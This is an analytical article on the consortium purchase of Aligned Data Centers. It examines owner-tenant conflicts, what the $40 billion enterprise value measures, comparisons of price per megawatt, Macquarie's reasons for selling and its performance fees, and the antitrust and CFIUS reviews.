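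Nvidia's position is less clear, partly because descriptions of it have changed. At the launch it was offering technical help, and BlackRock called it a "technology partner" in June 2025. By October the buyers' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, was listing it as a founder in *Kirkland Represents AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), MGX, and BlackRock’s Global Infrastructure Partners*. A 2026 report on the Chinese financial website 金融界, *传贝莱德(BLK.US)与IFM接近敲定250亿美元收购Stack亚太数据中心*, counts it among AIP's investors. Nvidia could have invested when it became a full member, but "founder" is not good evidence of that, since the launch announcement did not name it as one.

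There is even less information about xAI's role. BlackRock called it a technology partner too, and Ropes & Gray wrote that xAI had given AIP "additional backing", which may or may not mean money.

### When an owner is also a tenant

These companies could do business with Aligned, whatever they have invested. In his interview with The National, Yahia said all the hyperscalers were Aligned's customers and accounted for more than 80% of its business. He also said Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia would bring "the technology expertise and the offtake". Offtake is a commitment to buy what a project produces, which for a data centre would normally mean leasing capacity.

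Microsoft is one of the largest hyperscalers, so Yahia's first remark implies that it was already a tenant. His second suggests that the buyers expected AIP's members to lease more. But Aligned has not published a lease with Microsoft, xAI or Nvidia, and Yahia was promoting a deal he had just signed. His remarks are better evidence of what the buyers intended than of any particular contract.

A tenant that owns a small part of its landlord still wants low rent. Suppose an AIP member indirectly owns 5% of Aligned and leases 100 MW at $125 per kilowatt per month, or $150 million a year. A 10% discount would save it $15 million a year as a tenant and cost it $750,000 as an owner, which is 5% of Aligned's lost income. The other owners would bear the remaining $14.25 million.

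Aligned's other owners include the investors behind GIP, MGX and AIP, so they have a strong reason to insist on a market rent. Shareholder agreements often require the other owners to approve any contract between the company and one of its owners. It is not known whether Aligned's owners have such a rule, or whether it would cover a company that is only a member of AIP.

Rivals such as Amazon or Google might worry less about rent than about Microsoft getting the best new sites. Refusing to lease to them would be very expensive for Aligned, given how much of its income comes from hyperscalers, and AIP promised at its launch to provide "full access on a non-exclusive basis" to a range of companies. Existing leases also continue when a landlord is sold. I think the likelier risk is smaller favours, such as offering Microsoft early access to a site where power will be available soon, or hinting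 at how much capacity a competitor has ordered.

Nvidia's possible conflict is different, because it sells chips mainly to Aligned's tenants. At AIP's launch, Nvidia offered to help the companies AIP invests in design AI data centres, so it could encourage Aligned to plan the power and cooling of new buildings around Nvidia's systems. Large tenants limit this influence, because they help plan the buildings they lease and don't always use Nvidia's chips. Google, for example, designs many of its own.

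In August 2026, Nvidia also announced plans with BlackRock and five other financial firms to create platforms for financing computing equipment. The platforms could raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, according to *Nvidia and partners aim to unlock $500bn in AI infrastructure spending* (Davison, 2026). A neocloud could then lease a building from Aligned and fill it with Nvidia chips financed through a BlackRock platform. If the neocloud failed, BlackRock's clients could lose money on both the building and the chips. No such arrangement at an Aligned site is public.

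Between them, GIP and MGX also have interests in CyrusOne and Vantage, which compete with Aligned for many sites, grid connections and tenants. An investor in two competing developers has to decide how to divide new investment between them, and may learn things from one that would be useful to the other.

The closing announcement does not define Aligned's promised "operational independence" or give rules for leases with AIP members. It leaves open who approves the largest contracts, whether a member can see confidential information about rival tenants, and how Aligned chooses between two customers who want the same power. Aligned's managers could run daily operations while the owners decided all three.

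### AIP's other investments

Aligned was AIP's first investment, and BlackRock still described it that way when reporting its third-quarter results in autumn 2026. AlphaSense's summary mentions no second purchase by AIP. The Meta data centre in Texas involves GIP and HPS, and MGX has separately explored a deal for DayOne, a Singapore data centre company, according to Dina.

AIP has been pursuing at least one more large purchase. On 24 September 2026, 金融界 reported that AIP and IFM Investors, an Australian fund manager, were in exclusive talks to buy the Asia-Pacific data centres of Stack Infrastructure. The sites are in Tokyo, Osaka, Melbourne, Sydney and Johor Bahru in Malaysia. Unnamed sources valued them at $20 billion to $25 billion, below the $30 billion or more that Stack's owner, Blue Owl, first sought. The buyers were still preparing to examine the business in detail, and a deal was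 not certain.

The Aligned sale took nine months from signing to closing. Even if AIP and IFM reached an agreement soon after those talks, they would probably still have been waiting for approvals in early December 2026. Aligned was very likely still AIP's only completed purchase then.

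## What does the $40 billion measure, and is the deal a record?

The $40 billion is an enterprise value, so the sellers received less than that for their shares. Macquarie did not split the figure into equity and debt at signing, according to techpartner.news' *Macquarie confident in AI, data centre future after US$40 billion Aligned sale*.

The best outside figure is the $21 billion equity cheque that Infrastructure Investor reported the day after signing. An equity cheque is the money that buyers and their investors put in themselves rather than borrow. Buyers normally pay at closing, so in October 2025 the $21 billion was probably the planned amount. The consortium has not confirmed it.

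If the figure is right, equity made up a little over half of the price, with about $0.90 of other funding for every dollar of equity. That is cautious by AIP's standards, since a $40 billion purchase would need only $12 billion of equity at the ratio in its launch targets. The most likely reason is that much of Aligned is unbuilt, and sites without tenants are hard to borrow against. The share of debt can rise later as Aligned signs leases and builds.

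### The other $19 billion

Subtracting $21 billion from $40 billion leaves about $19 billion. Three things could account for it, alone or together:

- **Existing debt.** Aligned already had loans and notes when the consortium bought it.
- **New acquisition debt.** The buyers borrow part of what they pay the sellers, and usually rely on the company's earnings to pay the interest.
- **Planned spending.** Some headline values include money that a company expects to spend on construction after the sale.

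The mix matters a lot to the sellers. The table shows three invented splits, in billions of dollars and ignoring fees, that all fit the reported figures.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' equity | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Existing debt, minus cash | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| New acquisition debt | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| Planned spending | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Headline value** | **40** | **40** | **40** |
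| Sellers receive for their shares | 21 | 30 | 25 |

The sellers receive the buyers' equity plus any debt raised to fund the purchase, so they could have received $21 billion or $30 billion with the same headline price and equity.

Existing debt is probably the largest part. Before signing, Aligned had announced slightly more than $10 billion of borrowing: $2.59 billion of securitised notes, a $600 million loan from Blackstone and the debt commitments of more than $7 billion from January 2025. The Blackstone loan was a secured credit facility for a campus near Salt Lake City, according to CommercialSearch, so it counts as debt rather than shareholders' investment.

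That total is only a rough guide to what Aligned owed. The company may not have drawn all of the loans, and it may have repaid some of the notes. But ODATA probably had debts of its own, and Aligned could have other, unannounced loans. Macquarie's count of more than $8 billion in sustainability-linked loans probably overlaps with the January 2025 commitments. If there were no overlap, the known borrowing would be about $18 billion, nearly enough to fill the gap.

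There is no public record of an acquisition loan, but buyers can arrange one privately. Aligned's two big financings since the deal was signed don't look like part of the purchase. Milbank (2026), the lenders' law firm, described the $2.58 billion facility of March 2026 as funding for later-stage development. The notes Aligned issued a week after closing were also its own borrowing.

Planned spending is the least likely explanation. In its October 2025 announcement, Macquarie Asset Management said that the value of AirTrunk, an Australian data centre company it had sold earlier, included "planned capital expenditure". It did not say this about Aligned's value. The $5 billion of growth capital is also separate from the $40 billion.

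Some shareholders, possibly including Mubadala and any Aligned managers who owned shares, may also have exchanged their old shares for new ones instead of taking cash. The exchanged shares would count towards the enterprise value, but the buyers wouldn't need cash for them. It is unclear whether the $21 billion would include them.

The split may also have changed between signing and closing, because Aligned kept building and borrowing. Some sale contracts fix the price of the shares in advance, while others fix the enterprise value and subtract the company's debt on the closing day. Under the second method, the sellers would receive $2 billion less if Aligned had borrowed another $2 billion, unless the contract gave them credit for the buildings funded by that debt. The parties have not disclosed which method they used.

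### Why the price per megawatt fell

Investors often compare data centre deals by dividing the price by the power capacity. For Aligned, this gives two answers:

- At signing: $40 billion ÷ 5,000 MW = $8 million per MW
- At closing: $40 billion ÷ 6,400 MW = $6.25 million per MW

Both are slight overestimates, because the owners gave the capacities as "more than" 5 GW and 6.4 GW. The 22% fall doesn't mean that the buyers got a discount.

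Planned capacity may consist of little more than land, permits and a place in the queue for a grid connection, so it costs far less than a working data centre. A company with 100 MW running, worth $14 million per MW, and 400 MW planned, worth $1 million per MW, would be worth $1.8 billion, or $3.6 million per MW. If it added another 140 MW of plans at the same $1 million per MW, its value would rise to $1.94 billion, but the average would fall to about $3 million per MW, even though its existing capacity had lost no value.

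The closing figure also divides a value agreed in October 2025 by the capacity nine months later, so $8 million is the better estimate of what the buyers agreed to pay per megawatt. However, the buyers may have known in October about some of the sites that Aligned added later, and allowed for them in their offer. The $8 million figure also averages working data centres with empty land.

### What leased data centres sell for

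Digital Realty's purchase of three data centres in Northern Virginia from Blackstone in June 2026 is a useful comparison because the two companies disclosed so much about it. Digital Realty paid $3.5 billion for the centres, which have a combined capacity of 288 MW. That is $12.2 million per MW, which is far too low.

First, Digital Realty acquired only 80% of two of the buildings and 50% of the third, a "blended" 64% of the equity (Blackstone, 2026). At that rate, all of the equity would be worth about $5.5 billion. Second, the $3.5 billion leaves out debt and the cost of finishing construction. The companies value the three data centres at $7.8 billion with both included, so the right calculation is $7.8 billion ÷ 288 MW, or about $27 million per MW.

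This is more than three times Aligned's $8 million, but hyperscalers with investment-grade ratings have leased all of the space in the Virginia buildings for 15 years, and the rent rises by 3.6% a year. Aligned's portfolio includes sites where construction hasn't started.

Three other Digital Realty data centres in Northern Virginia were valued at about $14 million per MW in 2023, half the 2026 figure. The investment firm TPG bought 80% of them that year in a deal that valued all three, with 104 MW of capacity, at $1.5 billion, according to Converge Digest.

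Higher rents explain the increase. The capitalisation rate, which is a building's yearly income after running costs divided by its value, was about 6% in the TPG deal and more than 6.5% in the Blackstone deal, so buyers in 2026 were not paying more for each dollar of income. But each megawatt was expected to earn about $1.8 million a year, compared with less than $0.9 million in 2023. Aligned's older buildings may still have leases from the cheaper period, which would make them worth less per megawatt than new buildings nearby, at least until the leases end.

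A fairer comparison would add the cost of finishing Aligned's sites, since the $27 million includes that cost for the Virginia ones. When Digital Realty and Blackstone formed their original venture in 2023, they expected to spend about $7 billion on roughly 500 MW in Virginia, Paris and Frankfurt, or about $14 million per MW, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Construction has probably become more expensive since then, so this figure is probably low.

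Suppose that 1 GW of Aligned's capacity was running at both dates and the rest was entirely unbuilt:

| | Signing | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Capacity still to build | 4 GW | 5.4 GW |
| Building cost at $14 million per MW | $56 billion | $76 billion |
| Total | $96 billion | $116 billion |
| Total per MW | $19 million | $18 million |

On this basis, the price per megawatt barely changed between signing and closing. It is also much closer to the $27 million in Virginia, though still well below it. Some gap makes sense because the Virginia buildings have tenants and will soon be finished, while Aligned's owners would have to wait years for rent and may never build some of the sites.

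The 1 GW figure is an assumption. With 500 MW running at signing, the total would be about $21 million per MW, and with 2 GW it would be about $16 million. Aligned's 5 GW may also include power for cooling and other uses, which Digital Realty's 288 MW excludes. If a site needs 1.3 MW of total power to run 1 MW of computers, for example, the consortium paid $10.4 million per MW of computing.

### Were bitcoin miners a bargain?

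On the day of the signing, Matthew Sigel, who heads digital asset research at the investment manager VanEck, compared Aligned with companies that mine bitcoin. Miners run many specialised computers to earn new coins, so they own sites with a lot of electrical power. Sigel calculated the same $8 million per MW for Aligned, and put publicly traded miners such as IREN, Riot, Cipher and Hut 8 at around $3 million, according to ForkLog. He said that miners able to get project financing could gain 150% to 500%, presumably in market value.

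The lower end of that range matches his own numbers, since a rise from $3 million to $8 million per MW is a gain of 167%. A 500% gain would have to start from about $1.3 million per MW, so it could only apply to a miner much cheaper than the typical one he described. Sigel is also not neutral, because VanEck manages digital asset funds and he was arguing that shares of companies in that industry were too cheap.

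The bigger problem is that a megawatt of capacity at a bitcoin mine differs from one at an AI data center. A bitcoin mine can shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, and it often operates from simple buildings with little backup power. Most AI tenants want backup generators, fast network connections and cooling for very dense racks. A buyer who pays $3 million per MW for a miner therefore gets mainly land and a grid connection.

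If building a proper data centre on a miner's site costs another $14 million per MW, the total is $17 million. That is only slightly less than the $19 million estimate for Aligned at signing, which assumed that a fifth of the capacity was already running. Some of the miner's electrical equipment might be reusable, which would widen the gap a little, but most of the apparent discount would still disappear. It is also unclear whether Sigel's $3 million included the miners' debts, or whether he counted their planned sites, as he did for Aligned.

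His wider point, that miners could become landlords for AI companies, has better support. In August 2025 the miner TeraWulf signed a ten-year, $3.7 billion contract to supply about 250 MW to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, with backing from Google. The contract averages $123 per kilowatt per month, a normal hyperscale rent. Hut 8's Texas lease, for at least $9.8 billion, is another example. Both sums are future revenue, not valuations, so TeraWulf's $14.8 million per MW over ten years is not comparable with the $8 million per MW the consortium paid for Aligned.

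### Is it the largest data centre deal?

The Aligned purchase appears to be the largest completed takeover of a data centre company. No larger one had been made public by early December 2026. Other recent transactions in the industry involve more money, but they are plans, contracts or construction programmes.

The parties described the deal more modestly at closing than at signing. At signing, Macquarie called it the largest data centre sale to date worldwide, with a footnote adding "By enterprise value." Its lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2025), announced the "Largest-Ever Global Data Center Transaction". At closing, the buyers called it "one of the largest private investments made to date in digital infrastructure", according to Aligned Data Centers. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026) used the same words, and Macquarie Asset Management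 made no record claim in its closing announcement.

Both descriptions may be accurate. Digital infrastructure also includes mobile phone towers and fibre-optic networks, and a "private investment" could be a construction project, so the largest takeover of a data centre company could be only one of the largest investments in that wider group. Nobody involved has explained the change in wording. In the press, Dina still called the deal the largest data centre acquisition on record and linked to a statement from Sterlington, the law firm that advised Aligned's managers.

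The main earlier takeovers were much smaller:

| Company | Year | Headline value | What the value includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Signed 2025, closed 2026 | about $40 billion | Equity and debt, minus cash |
| AirTrunk | 2024 | A$24 billion (US$16 billion) | Equity, debt and planned spending |
| CyrusOne | 2022 | about $15 billion | Equity and debt |
| Switch | 2022 | $11 billion | Probably equity and debt |
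| QTS | 2021 | $10 billion | Probably equity and debt |

The figure for QTS, which Blackstone bought, is from S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026).

AirTrunk, which Macquarie also sold, held the record before Aligned. Aligned's value is two and a half times AirTrunk's, and the real difference is probably larger because AirTrunk's figure includes money the company had not yet spent.

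The record doesn't depend on counting debt, either. The consortium's reported equity contribution of $21 billion is larger than the entire value of AirTrunk, including its debt and planned spending. This holds unless the reported contribution is more than $5 billion too high.

The Aligned deal was so large that it distorts statistics for the whole industry. S&P Global counted $45.7 billion of private equity investment in US data centres in 2025, the most in at least five years. Without Aligned, the total would have been $5.7 billion. S&P Global counted the deal in the year of signing, at what appears to be its full enterprise value. Much of the 2025 total was therefore money that the buyers did not pay until 2026 and debt that Aligned may have taken on years earlier.

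### Bigger numbers that are not takeovers

SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, came close to breaking the record within months. It spent part of 2025 negotiating to buy Switch, a US data centre operator, for about $50 billion, but halted the talks in January 2026. According to *SoftBank Ends Talks Over $50bn Purchase of Data Center Firm Switch* (Oladimeji, 2026), people inside SoftBank worried about financing the purchase and managing so many data centres. A sale would probably also have faced a US national security review, as Aligned's did.

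Switch's owners then considered listing the company on the stock market at a value of about $60 billion including debt, according to The Star's *SoftBank hits brakes on US$50bil US data centre deal* (2026). That would value Switch above what the consortium paid for Aligned, but it would not be a larger takeover, because owners who list a company usually sell only some of the shares. The comparison suggests that the price of Aligned was not out of line with the market. Switch's owners had paid $11 billion for the company less than four years earlier and were hoping for a value more than five times as high.

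SoftBank agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an investment manager that is one of Switch's owners. Bloomberg's *SoftBank to Buy DigitalBridge in $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) put the offer at $4 billion including debt. DigitalBridge manages data centre investments worth many times that, but most of the money in them belongs to its clients. SoftBank would get the manager's fees and some influence over the data centres, but not ownership of all of them.

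AIP's possible purchase of Stack's Asia-Pacific data centres would not break the record either, since its reported value of $25 billion is well below Aligned's $40 billion (The American Bazaar, *BlackRock-backed consortium in talks for $25 billion acquisition of Stack’s data centers*, 2026).

Construction programmes can be far larger. Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI, has a headline cost of $500 billion and funders including SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank pauses $50bn AI data center operator acquisition talks*. That money is for building new sites over several years. The Aligned purchase mostly transferred an existing company between groups of investors, and paying the former owners did not add any capacity.

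Contracts for computing can also exceed $40 billion. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic signed a $45 billion agreement with Nscale, a neocloud, and the two were later discussing another of the same size, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. The customer in such a contract pays to use computers for several years. The price normally covers chips and electricity as well as the building, and the customer doesn't own the data centre when the contract ends.

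## Why did Macquarie sell, and what did it earn?

Macquarie sold because its funds eventually have to return their investors' money and because buyers were keen. It earned large performance fees, but its listed parent, Macquarie Group, has not disclosed how much came from Aligned.

### The sellers

Two Macquarie funds sold Aligned. Macquarie Infrastructure Partners IV (fund IV) first invested in 2018, and its successor (fund V) joined in 2020. The funds' co-investors sold their shares too.

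Macquarie's funds held about 50% of Aligned and its co-investors another 20%, according to an October 2025 Reuters report carried by techpartner.news. That leaves about 30% unexplained. The official announcements name only the funds and their "co-invest partners" as sellers, so Macquarie may be counting some owners as partners that Reuters did not. Aligned's managers could also have owned shares. They had their own law firm in the sale, but they might have needed one just to negotiate their new contracts.

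Two smaller shareholders have identified themselves. CenterSquare, an investment manager, had invested alongside Macquarie, according to Connect Money's *CenterSquare to Realize Investment as Aligned Data Centers Acquired in $40B Deal*. GEM Realty Capital, a Chicago property investor, announced that the consortium would also buy its stake and called the sale "a tremendous outcome".

The buyers reportedly put in $21 billion of equity. If that was the price of all the shares, the two Macquarie funds' half was worth about $10.5 billion. How the funds divided it is not public. Fund IV had raised $5 billion for all its investments, according to Infrastructure Investor's *Macquarie’s MIP IV closes on $5bn hard-cap* (2019), so even a third of the $10.5 billion would equal 70% of everything it raised.

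### Did Mubadala sell?

Mubadala became a "minority partner" in 2023, but Aligned Data Centers did not disclose the size or price of the stake. Aligned then expected to have more than 2.5 GW once it had built all its planned sites. That is half the total it gave when the parties signed the $40 billion sale, so Mubadala invested before much of the expansion.

Arevalo reported in *Aligned Data Centers deal concludes as one of largest private investments* that the buyers acquired 100% of Aligned's equity. Mubadala could still have kept an indirect stake by swapping its shares for shares in a holding company that the buyers set up to own all of Aligned.

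A cash sale seems somewhat more likely, because the consortium never named Mubadala as a continuing investor and Abu Dhabi could stay invested through MGX, which Mubadala helped found.

If Mubadala did sell, Abu Dhabi money was on both sides of the deal, but this probably had little effect on the price. If, for example, Mubadala sold 10% of Aligned and MGX bought 30%, adding $1 billion to the price of all Aligned's shares would bring Mubadala $100 million and cost MGX $300 million. Abu Dhabi would therefore still want a low price, unless outside investors had supplied most of MGX's money. Macquarie led the sale and had a strong incentive to push for a high price.

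### Why sell a company that is still growing?

Funds like these have a limited life, often 10 to 12 years, and investors usually can't withdraw their money early. Even if its investment has risen in value, a pension fund eventually needs cash to pay pensions.

Aligned had also outgrown fund IV. A data centre developer keeps needing more equity to build, but a fund of this kind stops raising money once it closes to new investors, as fund IV did in January 2019. Macquarie had brought in co-investors to fill the gap, but it would have had to keep finding more. The consortium promised Aligned $5 billion of growth capital, which is as much as the whole of fund IV.

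Macquarie had alternatives to selling Aligned to outsiders. A manager can move a company into a "continuation fund", a new fund that buys it from the old one and lets existing investors choose between taking cash and staying in. It can also borrow against a fund's investments and distribute the money to investors. Michael Silverton, who runs Macquarie Group's investment banking arm, mentioned both methods in the group's *2026 Full Year Results Presentation* (2026) as ways to return money when conditions aren't right for a sale. Fund IV's age therefore explains why Macquarie needed an exit, but not why it chose to sell to outsiders. A continuation fund for Aligned would have needed billions of dollars to pay the investors who wanted to leave, and billions more for construction.

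Investors in infrastructure funds had also been waiting longer for their money. They track this with a ratio called DPI, the cash a fund has paid out divided by the cash investors have paid in. A November 2025 presentation by Infrastructure Investor (2025) reported a "significant DPI slowdown".

A manager that doesn't return cash may struggle to raise its next fund. More than 70% of the commitments to Macquarie's sixth fund in this series, which closed in June 2025, came from existing clients (Macquarie Asset Management, 2025). By May 2026 Macquarie was raising a seventh, with a target of $7 billion, and a large payout from Aligned would help it attract investors. The Texas teachers' pension fund has committed $100 million (Mackanych, 2026).

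Fund V was younger and under less pressure to sell. But buyers generally pay more for control of a company than for a minority stake, so two funds with the same manager have good reason to sell together.

### Did Macquarie think the boom had peaked?

The day after the signing, Macquarie's head, Ben Way, told Reuters that the sale was not a sign that the data centre boom had peaked. He said Aligned was at "a great spot to exit" and that the industry had "a long way to go".

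Macquarie's other investments give this some support. Eight days before the signing, it announced it would invest up to $5 billion in a partnership with Applied Digital, to help fund that company's first two data centres for high-performance computing. It also kept its investments in several other data centre companies, including Netrality in the United States and VIRTUS in the UK.

But Macquarie had sold AirTrunk in 2024, and between October 2025 and March 2026 Macquarie Group's investment banking arm sold its stake in another developer, Prime Data Centers, earning what Silverton called a "very strong return". Infrastructure investors normally sell mature companies and back newer projects, whether or not they expect a downturn.

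Way also had reasons to sound confident. The sale had not closed, and a seller does not want its buyers to have second thoughts. Macquarie's remaining data centre investments would lose value if investors decided the boom was ending.

The sale is little evidence of what Macquarie forecast, because fund IV would have had to sell Aligned within a few years anyway. The timing is slightly more informative. In May 2026 Way told analysts that demand for the companies Macquarie was selling was the strongest "in some time", and gave Aligned as an example. Macquarie could have waited a few years but sold while demand was strong, so it presumably didn't expect a later price high enough to justify the risk of waiting. It could believe that without expecting a crash, and even while expecting AI to keep growing for years.

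### How performance fees work

Macquarie charges its funds an annual base fee that depends mainly on how much of the investors' money it manages. It can also earn a performance fee if a fund or investment does better than an agreed benchmark.

Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund and agree that the manager will receive 20% of any profit above a return of 8% a year. Five years later the fund sells its only company for $200 million. At 8% a year, the investors' money would have grown to $147 million, so the extra profit is $53 million. The manager gets about $11 million, and the investors keep $189 million. In many funds, once investors have received their 8%, the manager can take a larger share of the remaining profit until it has 20% of the entire profit, which in this example would be $20 million.

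Poor results from a fund's other investments can eliminate most of the manager's fee. If the same fund had put another $100 million into a second company and only got its money back, it would have $300 million after five years. The benchmark would be $294 million, and the manager's fee would fall to about $1 million. A co-investor that had backed only the successful company would still owe the full fee on its own share. This may be why Macquarie Group lists fees from Aligned's co-investors separately from those of fund IV. The terms of both fee arrangements are private.

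### What Macquarie has disclosed

Performance fees at Macquarie rose from A$837 million to A$1.38 billion in the year to 31 March 2026, according to Macquarie Group (2026). They made up 29% of the asset manager's net operating income.

Only part of these fees came from Aligned. Macquarie Group lists fund IV and Aligned's co-investors among the sources, along with an Asian infrastructure fund, co-investors in a Korean private equity fund and funds for wealth clients. Fund IV's fee also depends on its other investments. The A$544 million increase does not measure Aligned's contribution either. Aligned could have brought in more than that if, for example, some of the previous year's fees did not recur.

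The only firm upper limit on the fees from Aligned that year is the A$1.38 billion total. At the exchange rate Macquarie used for the AirTrunk sale, that is about US$920 million, less than 5% of the $21 billion equity payment.

Macquarie earned A$756 million of the fees in the six months to September 2025, which ended two weeks before the signing, and A$625 million in the next six months. If it waited for a signed agreement before counting any fees from the sale, those fees were at most A$625 million. But the annual results don't show in which half it counted them.

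Macquarie recorded all these fees almost four months before the sale closed. Frank Kwok, Macquarie Group's chief financial officer, told analysts that it records such fees only when it is very unlikely to have to reverse them. For a fee from a fund, it applies this test to the fund as a whole. Macquarie was therefore confident about fund IV's overall return by March, though not necessarily certain that regulators would approve the sale. A high valuation of Aligned might have justified some of the fee even if the sale had not closed.

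Macquarie Group did not name fund V as a source of fees in the year to March, so any fee it earns from Aligned may come later. Kwok said that performance fees usually come near the end of a fund's life and that fund IV was just reaching that stage. Fees that depended on the closing would belong in the results for the six months to September 2026.

Macquarie Group's shareholders don't keep all of this money. Some goes to staff through profit sharing, the main reason the group's costs rose that year, and some goes in tax. Selling Aligned also reduces future base fees, because the funds return money that Macquarie was paid to manage. Macquarie invests some of its own money in its funds, A$3 billion in total at the end of March, and may have made a profit on Aligned that way, though it has not disclosed one. Macquarie Group's shares rose 5.1% the day after the signing, when the Australian market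 gained 0.9%, which suggests investors expected the sale to be valuable to the group.

### What did the funds' investors earn?

Neither Macquarie nor the pension funds that invested have published a figure for the return on Aligned. Pension funds usually report the return on a whole fund, which would combine Aligned's return with those of fund IV's other companies.

When fund IV finished raising money, it was targeting a return of 10–12% a year after fees. At that rate, each dollar invested in April 2018 would have grown to between $2.20 and $2.55 by the closing. The target was ordinary for the industry, as Infrastructure Investor's data show average returns of 7–13% a year for funds started between 2010 and 2021, depending on their size and age. Fund IV must be beating its benchmark, since it has earned Macquarie a performance fee, but the benchmark may be lower than the target.

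Dividing the $40 billion by Aligned's 2018 value would greatly overstate Macquarie's return, because lenders and shareholders put in billions of dollars after that, including the new equity raised in January 2025.

Suppose Aligned was worth $1.5 billion in 2018, including $1 billion of equity. If investors added another $5 billion in January 2025 and then sold all the shares for $21 billion, they would have received 3.5 times their total investment of $6 billion. Dividing the $40 billion price by the 2018 value of $1.5 billion would give a misleading return of 27 times.

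Investors' individual results also vary widely around that average. The table continues the example with two possible values for the existing shares just before the new money arrived.

| | Existing shares worth $10 billion | Existing shares worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| New investors' share of the company | 33% | 50% |
| New investors receive | $7 billion (1.4 times their money) | $10.5 billion (2.1 times) |
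| 2018 investors receive | $14 billion (14 times) | $10.5 billion (10.5 times) |

A higher valuation in 2025 leaves the early investors with a larger share of the company. In the first case, the 2018 investors' multiple is ten times that of the new investors, but their annual return is about 38%, compared with 25%, because they held their stakes for more than eight years and the new investors for only 18 months. Fund V, which invested in 2020, could have earned a very different return from fund IV on the same company.

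## Which governments reviewed the sale, and what concerns does Abu Dhabi's stake raise?

US antitrust officials and Brazil cleared the sale within three months of the signing. A US national security review very likely took place too, because one of the buyers is state-backed, but nobody has confirmed it.

### The reviews on record

| Authority | Known outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | Ended the antitrust waiting period early | 17 December 2025 |
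| Brazil | Approved the sale | Reported 13 January 2026 |
| European Commission, Chile, Colombia, Mexico | No decision reported | – |
| CFIUS, the US committee on foreign investment | No filing or clearance disclosed | – |

In the United States, the parties to a large takeover must notify both antitrust agencies and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. The Federal Trade Commission's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026) lists a deal between Mariana US Aggregator and Aligned Energy Holdings. Aligned issues its securitised notes under the latter name, according to Sustainalytics' reviews. Mariana is almost certainly a company the consortium set up for the purchase, although its owner does not appear in the notice.

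Ending the wait early means that neither agency planned to act during the waiting period. It is not a formal approval, and both can still sue later. But the wait ended only nine weeks after the signing, and an in-depth US merger investigation usually takes many months, so the agencies apparently saw no serious problem in GIP's and MGX's interests in Aligned's competitors.

Brazil reviewed the sale because it included ODATA, Aligned's Latin American business. BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026) reported the approval, which presumably came from CADE, the country's competition authority. It is unclear whether the approval came with conditions.

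ODATA also operates in Mexico, Chile and Colombia. Mexico's telecoms regulator, IFT, examined Aligned's earlier purchase of ODATA because Macquarie already had a Mexican telecoms infrastructure business, including mobile phone towers. That overlap ended when Macquarie sold Aligned, and Mexico has since moved merger reviews to a new antitrust commission.

Aligned has no known data centres in Europe, but the European Commission could still have reviewed the sale, because that depends on the revenues of the companies taking control. Two groups with large European sales may have to notify the Commission when they buy joint control of a business elsewhere, so a filing would suggest that at least two of the buyers share control of Aligned. Routine clearances seldom make the news, so the lack of coverage is only weak evidence that there was no review in Europe or Latin America.

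The two known clearances came more than six months before the closing, so they don't explain the delay. The parties have not said which other approvals they needed.

### How a CFIUS review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign investments for national security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the departments of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy.

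CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a US business. No fixed percentage defines control, so an investor with 20% of the shares may have it if they can veto the company's budget and choose its chief executive. The committee can also review a stake that doesn't give control if the business deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. An ordinary data centre doesn't automatically count as critical infrastructure under these rules, though one at a landing point for undersea cables does.

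Filing is usually voluntary, but it is compulsory if, for example, a foreign government owns at least 49% of an investor that is buying at least 25% of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. MGX's share of Aligned is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether this rule applied.

Kuwait and Singapore were also involved. Their state investors had put money into AIP, and Kuwait may also have invested in Aligned more directly. A passive stake in a fund run by a US manager normally raises fewer questions than a direct investment like MGX's.

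A full review has up to four stages:

1. The parties file a notice that describes the deal, the investors and the US business.
2. The committee has 45 days to review it, while US intelligence agencies assess the threat from the investor.
3. If concerns remain, the committee can investigate for another 45 days, or slightly longer in exceptional cases. Deals that would give a foreign government control normally reach this stage.
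4. The committee clears the deal, clears it with conditions or refers it to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

The parties can also withdraw their notice and file again, which restarts the clock.

The committee considers what the investor might want to do and is able to do, what weaknesses in the business it could exploit, and how much harm would follow. Location can also matter. Aligned's Utah campuses, for example, are near a National Security Agency data centre.

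If CFIUS sees a risk it can manage, it negotiates conditions with the parties. For a company like Aligned, it could bar a foreign owner from the buildings and from information about tenants. It could also vet suppliers of sensitive equipment, appoint an outside auditor, make the owners sell a particular site, or require that US citizens run security.

President Trump's February 2025 *America First Investment Policy* memorandum said that such conditions should generally be concrete steps a company can finish by a set date, not permanent obligations. Replacing a suspect control system would fit that policy, but limiting what an owner can see would not, because the limits have to last as long as the ownership does.

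US law generally forbids officials to publish what the parties file, and exempts it from freedom of information requests. The filings contain commercial secrets, and CFIUS's analysis draws on classified intelligence. The committee therefore doesn't normally confirm even that a review exists, though the parties can announce one themselves.

### Did CFIUS review this sale?

Neither the buyers nor Macquarie mentioned CFIUS in their closing announcements. *MGX and Consortium Close Acquisition of Aligned Data Centers*, a notice from MGX's law firm, Skadden, doesn't mention it either.

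The day after the signing, Data Center Frontier's *BlackRock-Led Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers* (2025) said a CFIUS review was "expected" because foreign state money was going into infrastructure critical to AI, but the article's summary described the deal as subject to one. The article cited no filing or official for either statement, and a note at the end says OpenAI's GPT-5 helped write parts of it.

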